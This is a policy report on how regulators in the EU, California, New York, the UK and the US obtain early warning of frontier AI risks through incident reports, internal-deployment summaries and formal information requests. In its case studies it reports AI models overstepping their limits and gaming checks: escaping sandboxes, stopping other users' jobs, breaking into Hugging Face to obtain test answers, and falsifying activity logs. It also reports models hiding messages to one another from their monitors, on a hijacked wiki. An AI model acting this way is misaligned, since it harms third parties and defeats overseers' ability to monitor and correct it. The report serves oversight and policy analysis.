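# How regulators get early warning of frontier AI risks from developers

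## Why developers learn of risks before governments do

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and these developers are usually the first to learn what a new model can do and what goes wrong with it. Governments want this information early because a capable model may help attackers break into computer networks or make weapons, and may cause damage nobody asked for while carrying out an ordinary task. Governments get it through legally required reports, formal demands for documents, tests that developers permit before release, outside assessors who work inside the company, employees who raise concerns, staff who change jobs, and personal contacts.

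The authorities that receive information from developers include regulators, which have legal power to demand it or impose measures, and testing institutes, which are government bodies that evaluate models but cannot force a developer to hand anything over. Both want early warning, meaning information that arrives while there is still time to change what the developer does or prepare others for it.

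### One model from training to general release

Claude Mythos Preview is a useful case to follow because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the public test report released with the model on 7 April 2026, describes at length what surprised the company.

A developer starts learning about a model's risks during training, when it saves snapshots of the model, tests them and reads records of what the model does in its practice tasks. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used software to summarise several hundred thousand of these records, and researchers reviewed the summaries. They found that the model occasionally got round the network restrictions of its training environment and downloaded data that let it skip the work. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. The model also showed early signs of very strong general capabilities. The public learned that the model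 existed only through a data leak in March, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026).

By then Anthropic's staff were already using the model. This internal deployment began on 24 February, after a 24-hour safety review that was Anthropic's first of this kind. A team of safety researchers and security specialists ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel, found no evidence that the model was coherently pursuing goals of its own, and recommended going ahead.

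Daily use then revealed problems the review had missed. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all of them with early versions. When a researcher told one version to stop a single evaluation job, it stopped every similar job on the server, including other people's. In a test, a simulated user told another version to break out of a secured computer and send the researcher a message. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

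Anthropic gives three reasons for the miss. The worst behaviours are rare, so testers need a great many transcripts to find one. Automated testers struggle to imitate the very long working sessions in which such behaviours occur, and a 24-hour window pushes people towards the most blatant failures. A government evaluator with a copy of the model and a few weeks would probably face the first two limits as well, so part of the developer's head start comes from using the model every day.

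Internal versions of a model can also differ from any version that outsiders later examine. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that companies often run "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give internal systems permissions that no customer receives, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. A public release leads to user complaints, outside research and press coverage that the developer doesn't control, while internal use produces none of these signals. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list information that developers should share and outsiders usually lack, including how long models run without human steering, what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried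 to get the model to fool its monitors.

Pre-release testing gives some outsiders their first direct look at a model. Anthropic gave external groups, including government organisations, access to Mythos Preview for tests on cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. External testing showed that the model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no earlier frontier model had done. Such testers see how one snapshot of the model performs on their own tasks, but they don't see the developer's log of incidents from internal use unless the developer shares it.

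On 7 April Anthropic released the model to a limited set of partners that maintain important software, under a programme named Project Glasswing. It withheld the model from general release largely because the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In Heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*, a company spokesperson said that Anthropic had briefed senior US officials before any external release. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic was briefing several bodies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defence of civilian networks in the US. Yet two weeks later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CISA had no access to the model, although some other agencies were using it. Without access, an agency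 cannot check what the developer chose to tell it in a briefing.

The first model of this class to reach the general public was a successor, Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June, which anyone could then probe within the limits of its safeguards. Events in the days before its release also showed that developers do not always learn of risks first. Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of testing in a public bounty programme had not produced a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across the board. The UK government's testing institute made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Skilled outsiders can find things that the developer has missed, but only if they are given access.

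### Early warning and lead time

Lead time is the time from when an authority learns of a risk to when the related release or harm occurs. It is negative when the authority learns afterwards.

An invented example shows how much depends on the way a warning reaches regulators. A developer starts using a new model internally on 30 March and plans to release it on 18 May. On 6 April an engineer discovers that the model can escape its test environment.

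| Route | Date the authority learns | Lead time before release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer files an incident report on the last day of a 15-day legal limit | 21 April | 27 days |
| A testing institute with an advance copy comes across the same behaviour | 11 May | 7 days |
| The developer mentions it only in a quarterly risk summary | 30 June | −43 days |

With 27 days of lead time, an authority can ask questions, run its own test and argue for a delay. Seven days may be enough to warn a few network operators but is hardly enough for them to repair anything, so a positive lead time does not guarantee a useful warning. The 30 June summary describes something that has already happened. The example's 15 days match the limit in California's law. Under the 72-hour limit that Kwon and Casper describe for New York, the report would arrive by 9 April and the lead time would grow to 39 days.

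All of this is measured against the date of the public release. If the danger is that the model does damage inside the company, the relevant date is 30 March, and every route is late, by 22, 42 and 92 days. The Mythos Preview briefings raise the same difficulty. "Before any external release" could mean one day's notice or six weeks', and six weeks before the 7 April release the model was just going into internal use.

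### Who can compel and who can only ask

The EU AI Office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act lets it require developers to hand over documents and answer questions.

In California, developers report to the Office of Emergency Services under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which the Attorney General enforces. The state can therefore compel developers to report, but Kwon and Casper note that for internal use, developers have to provide only a summary of their risk assessments, without the underlying test data.

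New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office with rulemaking authority inside the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That office and the state's Attorney General will both be able to compel large developers to meet their obligations, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

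The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is part of the Cabinet Office and studies the risks of advanced AI so that governments understand them. It can only ask developers for access. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, criticised AISI's reliance on voluntary cooperation and called for a regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

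The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates their models for national security risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. That page's title has been the centre's official name since autumn 2026. The centre too can only ask developers to cooperate, and its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

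### The jurisdiction problem

A regulator with the legal power to compel disclosure still has to know when to use it. Kwon and Casper write that a regulator usually establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction, then compels disclosure, assesses compliance and enforces the law. With internal deployment, the first step is the problem, because whether the law covers a model may depend on facts that only the developer has: how much computing power went into training it, what it can do, what the company uses it for and whether it counts as deployed. The regulator cannot compel the developer to disclose these facts until it has shown that the law applies.

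Kwon and Casper's clearest example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill two US senators introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and even the model itself "on request". But officials can send a request only to a company they know the law covers, and they have no sign of a model that is used only inside the company. The bill's main sanction, a ban on deployment, applies only when a developer gives outsiders access. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a highly capable internal system for years in breach of the bill, and officials would find out only if a whistleblower came forward or the company eventually released the system.

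Officials can easily identify the best-known developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is harder for them to know what information to request. In the version of New York's law that Kwon and Casper analysed, large developers must register with the state and renew every two years. Officials can learn from the register who the developers are, but not which models they run internally. California has no register.

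The EU's AI Act has wider reach on paper. It covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of its recitals treats a model inside such a system as if the company had placed it on the market. On that reading, most internal models in operational use fall within the law. But Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to see mainly a high-level safety framework and reports of serious incidents for models that stay inside the company, because developers must file a detailed report on a model only once they place it on the market. But if the recital counts internal use as placing on the market, the detailed report should be due then too. Kwon and Casper themselves call key boundaries of the Act untested.

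Other industries avoid this circular problem by making disclosure a condition of starting. Drug companies in the US must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they test on people, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site at nuclear facilities. AI developers can train a model and use it internally without any comparable step. Regulators learn about such a model only if the developer volunteers information, the developer has a duty to report without being asked, or a third party speaks up.

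### Sorting the channels

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor commissioned, treats transparency rules, third-party evaluation, whistleblower protection and the reporting of harmful events as separate remedies for "information deficits". For early warning, it also matters whether the developer must share information under each remedy and who starts the exchange.

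| Who starts | The developer must speak | The developer may stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Incident reports, periodic risk summaries, registration | Briefings, calls to personal contacts |
| Authority | Formal requests for information, investigations | Proposals to test a model before release, informal questions |
| Someone else | None | Embedded assessors (outside evaluators with access close to an employee's), whistleblowers, former staff now in government, affected companies |

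The jurisdiction problem most affects the channels that an authority starts, since officials must already suspect something to know what to request. The weak point of channels that the developer starts is its own judgement about what is worth reporting, which a legal duty narrows but does not remove. The bottom row does not depend on officials' suspicions or the company's willingness to report. New York partly allows for this by requiring its new office to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as from developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

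Access agreements, the voluntary arrangements that set the terms on which a developer gives a government body models or information, fit the table only roughly, because no law makes a developer sign one but a developer that signs has made a promise. In May 2026 CAISI announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before they are publicly available, and developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their older deals and that CAISI still had no permanent legal standing.

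An access agreement lets a developer share information with a government body, while a non-disclosure agreement with an employee keeps information inside the company. Non-disclosure terms can also accompany disclosure. Charnock and colleagues, for example, suggest that developers give sensitive details to outside reviewers who promise to keep them confidential. A developer may have all of these agreements in force at once. The access agreement covers what the company itself hands over, and does not by itself release an engineer from a non-disclosure agreement. An engineer who wants to tell the same government body about something the company left out has to rely on whistleblower law.

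## Reports that the law requires developers to file

Mandatory reporting can alert officials to problems they don't yet suspect. When a developer notices an event, it checks the event against a legal definition and, if it fits, reports it to a named office before a deadline. Three laws create such duties for frontier models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. All three require developers to report individual incidents and to give some regular account of risk. In California and New York, that account includes a confidential summary of the dangers of internal deployment.

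The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the amended New York law, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, share most of their wording. In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The deadlines in days come from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* is the source for the EU fines below, which the Commission has been able to impose only since August 2026.

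| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
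| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, with the same definition | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from establishing the incident or having grounds for a reasonable belief in it | "Without undue delay"; under the Code 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate rule |
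| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); in 24-hour cases the police or another suitable authority | New office in the Department of Financial Services; in 24-hour cases as in California | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

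In both states, any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold must report incidents. The penalty clauses cover only large developers, those whose revenue (with affiliates) exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A start-up with a frontier model would therefore have to report an incident under California's SB 53 but would face no fine under that law for failing to do so.

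The fines are small for the companies that can face them. The $1 million maximum is 0.2% of the revenue at which a developer starts to count as large. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million before passing the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The EU maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

### What counts as an incident

California and New York recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

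1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

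These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

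Deception is the only kind of incident that developers must report even if no one has been harmed. The two states require them to report the theft of a model's weights only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so a foreign intelligence service could copy the most capable model in the world without the developer having to tell either state.

The 24-hour rule is also narrow, because it covers only events that already meet one of the four definitions of a critical safety incident and that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a model broke into a hospital's network without deceiving its developer, and nobody had yet been harmed, the plain wording of the rule would not require a report within 24 hours.

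The EU's Code sets deadlines by the kind of harm. Developers have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day category explicitly includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by an intruder or by the model itself. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the developer must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

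The first EU report covers what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. Updates follow at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The Commission issued a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

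All three laws have a gap around near misses, which are often the most useful events for early warning. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers need not file an incident report about a near miss, but if a serious incident occurs later, they should include any connected pattern of near misses in their reports on it. The AI Office also receives a Model Report, a detailed risk document, when a model goes on the market. A near miss obliges the developer to revise that report only if the developer concludes that the event materially undermines its case for calling the risks acceptable. The developer then has a "reasonable amount of time" to revise the report and five business days to share the revision.

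### Regular reports on internal deployment

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their frontier models internally. Summaries are due every three months by default, but a developer can set a different "reasonable" schedule by informing Cal OES in writing. In New York, the state's own office must agree to the different schedule.

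Developers must summarise "any assessment", so a developer that does few assessments has little to report. SB 53 partly closes this gap. It requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they assess the risks of internal use, and the state can fine them for not following it. But developers set the thresholds in that framework themselves. Kwon and Casper add that neither state defines which model changes require a new summary between regular ones.

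Three months is a long time at the current pace of AI development. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before its limited release, and that whole period could fall between two quarterly filings.

The summaries are confidential, and both states exempt them from public records laws. An earlier version of SB 53 would have made developers publish their internal-use assessments, but lawmakers removed that requirement. Developers now upload the summaries through a portal, which also takes incident reports from the public, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York's office may pass both incident reports and summaries to other government bodies. California's sharing clause lets officials send incident reports to the federal government or other state agencies, but it doesn't mention the internal-use summaries, so a warning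 that appears only in a summary may well stay with Cal OES.

In the EU, the AI Office learns about internal use mainly from the Model Report. The report must describe how the developer has used the model, including to build or test other models. Developers must send it to the AI Office without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but a developer can take up to 15 more business days if it has the AI Office's trust and submits an interim report. Developers must also update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with some exceptions.

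The Code also requires a developer to estimate, in its safety framework, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached so far. In the Model Report, the developer must outline how it intends to improve the model over the next six months and how the model's successors may differ. None of the American state reports has to contain such forecasts. Forecasts can be wrong or vague, but they are the only part of these reports from which officials can learn about a dangerous model before anyone has built it.

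### Knowing who should be reporting

New York forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement gives the company's names, its addresses, its main owners and three people officials can contact with questions. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model passes to someone else. Developers can face penalties of $1,000 a day for missing or false statements. The office publishes the list of companies that have filed.

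Because New York will have a register of the developers its law covers, officials there will at least know which company to contact when a quarterly summary doesn't arrive. California's SB 53 creates no such register, so Cal OES must work out for itself which companies the law covers. The California legislature seems to have recognized this difficulty, since it told the state's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the law's definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who falls under them.

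Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission of each model that meets the criteria for systemic risk. This is more useful than a list of companies because officials learn that a particular model exists.

### One incident under three laws

In the earlier example, a developer starts using a model internally on 30 March, discovers a problem on 6 April and plans a release for 18 May. Here the year is 2027, when all three laws will apply, and the company is large, works partly in New York and has signed the EU Code. The model was doing an ordinary overnight programming job, and the example has two versions of what it did.

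In the first version, the model gives itself access to internal servers that it has no permission to use, then rewrites its activity log so that the monitoring software doesn't detect this. The model never leaves the company's network. In the second version, it breaks into another company's server to fetch data that would help with the job, and doesn't try to hide it. Nobody is hurt in either version, and the damage is small.

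| | Cal OES | New York's office | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, inside the company | 21 April, if the developer sees materially increased catastrophic risk | 9 April, on the same condition | Probably no incident report |
| Open, against another company | No incident report | No incident report | 11 April, if the breach is serious and the Act covers an unreleased model |

Developers must report a model that deceives them under the two American laws, and a model that harms an outsider under the European law. A developer could comply fully with all three laws and still report each incident only to American regulators or only to European ones.

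The dates also depend on when the clock starts. Suppose the engineers see the unauthorised access on 6 April but don't discover the rewritten log until 12 April. New York's 72 hours would then run from 12 April, when the developer has the facts for a reasonable belief, and end on 15 April. California's 15 days would arguably end on 27 April. The lead time before release would shrink from 39 days to 33 in New York and from 27 to 21 in California. New York's wording has an advantage because a company that knows enough can't postpone the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion.

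If the developer decides that the hidden version doesn't demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk, the two states may learn of it only in the next quarterly summary, after the release. In the open version, these reporting duties don't require the developer to tell the company whose server the model entered.

The condition about unreleased models in the EU column reflects a legal dispute. TNW interprets Article 55 as applying once a developer places a model on the market, which would exclude models still in internal use. However, the European Commission's *Recital 115*, from the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and signatories of the Code commit to tracking and reporting incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". This wording favours including unreleased models, but recitals only guide the interpretation of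 a law, and the Code is voluntary.

### What happened in 2026

An incident at OpenAI tested the American definitions in July 2026. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability, with their safety filters off, in an environment that was supposed to have no route to the open internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that connected to the outside, got out, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the test answers. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI realized that its own testing was the source.

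According to Cal OES, the California office that would have received a report, SB 53 did not require one for the hack. A deputy director of the office said at a hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. The office later added that the law isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

KQED explains the result by saying that the law covers only death, injury and catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute is less clear-cut, because it also has the deception trigger, and its exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception against the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to elicit hacking. According to Mission Local, the evaluation group METR found that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs. That looks a good deal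 like deceiving the developer to defeat its monitoring.

The remaining question is whether the incident "materially increased catastrophic risk". Breaking in to steal test answers is arguably a long way from causing 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. But it could also be argued that models which escape, coordinate and cover their tracks have shown the abilities that would make a catastrophe more likely. The legislature didn't say how to measure the increase, and under SB 53 the developer makes the first judgement. In this case the regulator agreed with the developer's decision not to report, but by then the incident was already public. If nobody outside the developer had noticed an incident, nobody would be able to check that judgement.

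State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local he believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI's leaders also opposed SB 1047, but since the hack they have called for strengthening SB 53.

In the European case, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. TNW reports that the Commission has since confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report, but the Commission won't say when. The missing date makes it hard to judge whether OpenAI filed the report "without undue delay".

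It is also unclear which deadline applied. The wiki takeover is hard to place in the Code's categories because the agents stole nothing and caused no measurable damage. OpenAI reported it anyway, which suggests that a developer under public scrutiny may file a report before settling how the incident should be classified. TNW also points to a weakness that no deadline can fix: the law relies on the developer to notice an incident, and outsiders spotted this one.

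### Who reads the reports

A report gives early warning only if someone qualified reads it soon. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but sets no deadline, and it does not require the agency to review the internal-use summaries. Cal OES is an emergency management agency, and its AI portal belongs to the state's cybersecurity centre. Judging whether a developer has underestimated a model's capacity for deception is different work from emergency management or cybersecurity.

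The EU AI Office has more specialists. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended in 2025 that the safety unit grow to 100, within a team of 200 for the whole Act. They also complained that nobody in the office was assigned to follow frontier developments, because the staff were always working to urgent deadlines.

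Regulators could also miss important reports if too many developers have to file on models far behind the frontier. The drafters assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the EU's computing threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to narrow the scope. New York has at least arranged funding for its new office by having large developers share the running costs.

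Little is known about how many reports regulators have received. California must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first as due on 1 January 2027, with none filed so far. New York's first is due a year later. Both will contain anonymised totals, so readers won't learn which company reported what. In the EU, TNW describes the wiki filing as the first serious incident report since the Commission gained the power to issue fines in August.

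This makes it hard to tell how well developers are complying. If California's first account shows no incidents, that could mean nothing reportable happened, developers read the definitions narrowly, or they didn't report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Enforcement is also hard to see from outside. In early 2026, a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had violated the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model. OpenAI disputes this, and the Attorney General's office would not tell Fortune (2026) whether it was investigating.

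### What fuller reports would contain

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require summaries of internal-use assessments but don't specify which facts the summaries should contain. Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap with questions about a model's capabilities, its use, its safeguards and the company's internal rules.

Under one proposal, developers would explain how each internal model relates to the public ones, how it scores on a few tests of AI research skill, and where its abilities have advanced sharply, for instance in cyberattacks. They would also report what share of the computing power spent on running models internally goes to the internal models. A sudden rise in that share could show officials that a company is automating its research, months before a new product appears. Developers would also state which uses their internal rules forbid, such as letting a model change its own weights,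 and roughly how many employees have access.

The proposal defines an internally deployed model more broadly than usual, including models that customers can also use if the developer gives them privileged work such as writing training code or running safety tests. This is sensible because a familiar public model may be far more dangerous with write access to the company's systems. The proposal also calls for new test scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first, which would catch a model that arrives just after a quarterly filing.

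Companies have reasons to object. Their answers could reveal a new training run to competitors, or show that a company has moved computing power to automated research, which could push others to do the same. Details of safeguards could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade them. Charnock and colleagues respond mostly by proposing different levels of access. The public would get high-level summaries, while regulators and trusted outside reviewers would get the sensitive parts through secure channels. Information about how models are related could go to regulators immediately and to everyone else after a short delay. Developers could also report computing power in relative rather than absolute terms.

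This answer is fairly convincing for reports to regulators, because the confidentiality it relies on already exists. Both states keep the summaries out of public records, and the EU receives Model Reports largely unredacted. The answer is less convincing about embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues concede that a company may still fear what regulators will think of its practices, but argue that finding problems with those practices early is in the company's own interest. That may be true over several years, but it is less obviously true for a company that wants to release a model next month.

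### Federal reporting, past and proposed

The US government once required developers to report much earlier in a model's life. In October 2023, President Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, in Executive Order 14110. Companies training, or planning to train, models using more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about that work, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024, the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports that would also cover plans for the following six months. The department never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

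Under that order, a plan to train a model triggered the duty to report, so the developer didn't have to decide whether anything had gone wrong. Officials would have known about a model before it existed, but would have learned about its dangers only when they received the test results. No federal duty has replaced the order's reporting duty.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, both proposed by early December 2026, would do more than require reports. Both would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Neither is law, and both would let stronger state laws remain in force. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers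 to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

A developer has more reason to report a risk if it needs the regulator's approval to release a model. Under SB 53, a developer that doesn't report a risk can still release its model, and the worst it faces is a fine if somebody finds out. The MONITOR Act would require approval before release, so a developer that gave the regulator nothing could not release its model. But approval would still come late for risks that arise inside the company before release.

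## Formal requests for information and investigations

In a formal request for information, officials choose the questions and the developer must answer them, whereas a developer filing an incident report chooses what to include. The EU AI Office has had the power to make such requests since 2 August 2026, a year after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect. Before then, it could only ask developers to cooperate, as it did in its talks with Anthropic about access to Claude Mythos.

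### From dialogue to fines

Since August 2025, the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office still prefers these talks but may use formal powers where talks aren't sufficient. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating formal powers: requests for information, evaluations and corrective measures.

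Under *Article 91* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documentation that the Act obliges a developer to keep, plus anything else it needs to judge whether the developer is complying. Each request must include its legal basis and purpose, the information required, a deadline and the fines for a false answer. A developer's lawyers may reply for it, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who support the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its work.

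If a developer's answers to a request for information are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. Article 92 of the EU AI Act also lets the office evaluate a model without first requesting information if it is investigating a systemic risk, particularly after the scientific panel has issued a formal alert.

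The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted two weeks before the powers took effect, allows officials evaluating a model to access its weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, with every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Officials can specify how fast the model must respond, so that a developer can't give them a connection too slow for testing. They can also require the developer to switch off logging, so that it can't see what they are testing for.

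Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw the model from the market or recall it. It can also accept commitments from the developer and make them legally binding.

Fines can follow at any of these stages. *Article 101* of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a company that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request or answers it falsely, refuses access for an evaluation, or ignores a corrective measure. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €15 million for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

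In urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. This is the AI Office power best suited to acting on an early warning, because the Commission can use it to stop a release while officials are still establishing the facts.

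### Simple requests and requests by decision

The AI Act distinguishes two kinds of request in investigations of AI systems, which are products such as chatbots rather than the models underneath them. The AI Office oversees systems that a developer builds on its own model. According to Mondaq, a company doesn't have to answer a "simple" request about such a system, but the Commission can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. If the Commission makes the request by formal decision, it can also fine the company for leaving things out. For these systems, the office can also interview people and inspect the developer's premises, while Articles 91 and 92 provide only for information about models and access to them.

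Article 91 doesn't distinguish between simple requests and decisions. Under it, the developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for failing to do so. Yet according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office headed its first letters to model developers "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* also describes a two-step procedure, in which the Commission can send a new request if a developer doesn't answer, and the developer risks a fine for not answering only after that.

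A developer that gives a false answer therefore risks the full fine from the start. The penalty for not answering is less certain. The Act's wording would allow the Commission to fine a developer that ignored the first letter. Under the procedure Euractiv describes, the developer would get a second chance, so it could miss one deadline without being fined while it prepared a release.

### The first requests

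The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. That date comes from Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. It fits an interview Euractiv published on 26 August, in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the Commission had used its new powers that week. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which must be too late because the interview had already been published. Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn that weekend, as Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* reported.

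The Commission sent some requests about safety and security to developers of the most advanced models. It asked how they use physical security and cybersecurity to protect their models from theft by people or AIs. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

Other requests concerned copyright and went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not responded to informal questions. Euractiv and Mondaq report that more than 30 companies received the copyright requests alone, whereas *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) gives the same figure for both subjects combined.

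The Commission didn't name the recipients. Mondaq's *AI round up August 2026* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as reported recipients of the security questions, and says the requests also covered what a developer does when a model breaks out of containment. But Virkkunen told Euractiv that some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. A week later, a Commission spokesman said it was "in close contact" with OpenAI and Anthropic, so those two companies may still have been answering informally in August, without a formal request.

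Mätzler had found the AI Office very cooperative before August. The letters made clear that it now expected developers to have checked whether the rules on general-purpose models and systemic risk applied to them, drafted their documentation, appointed a representative, and either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

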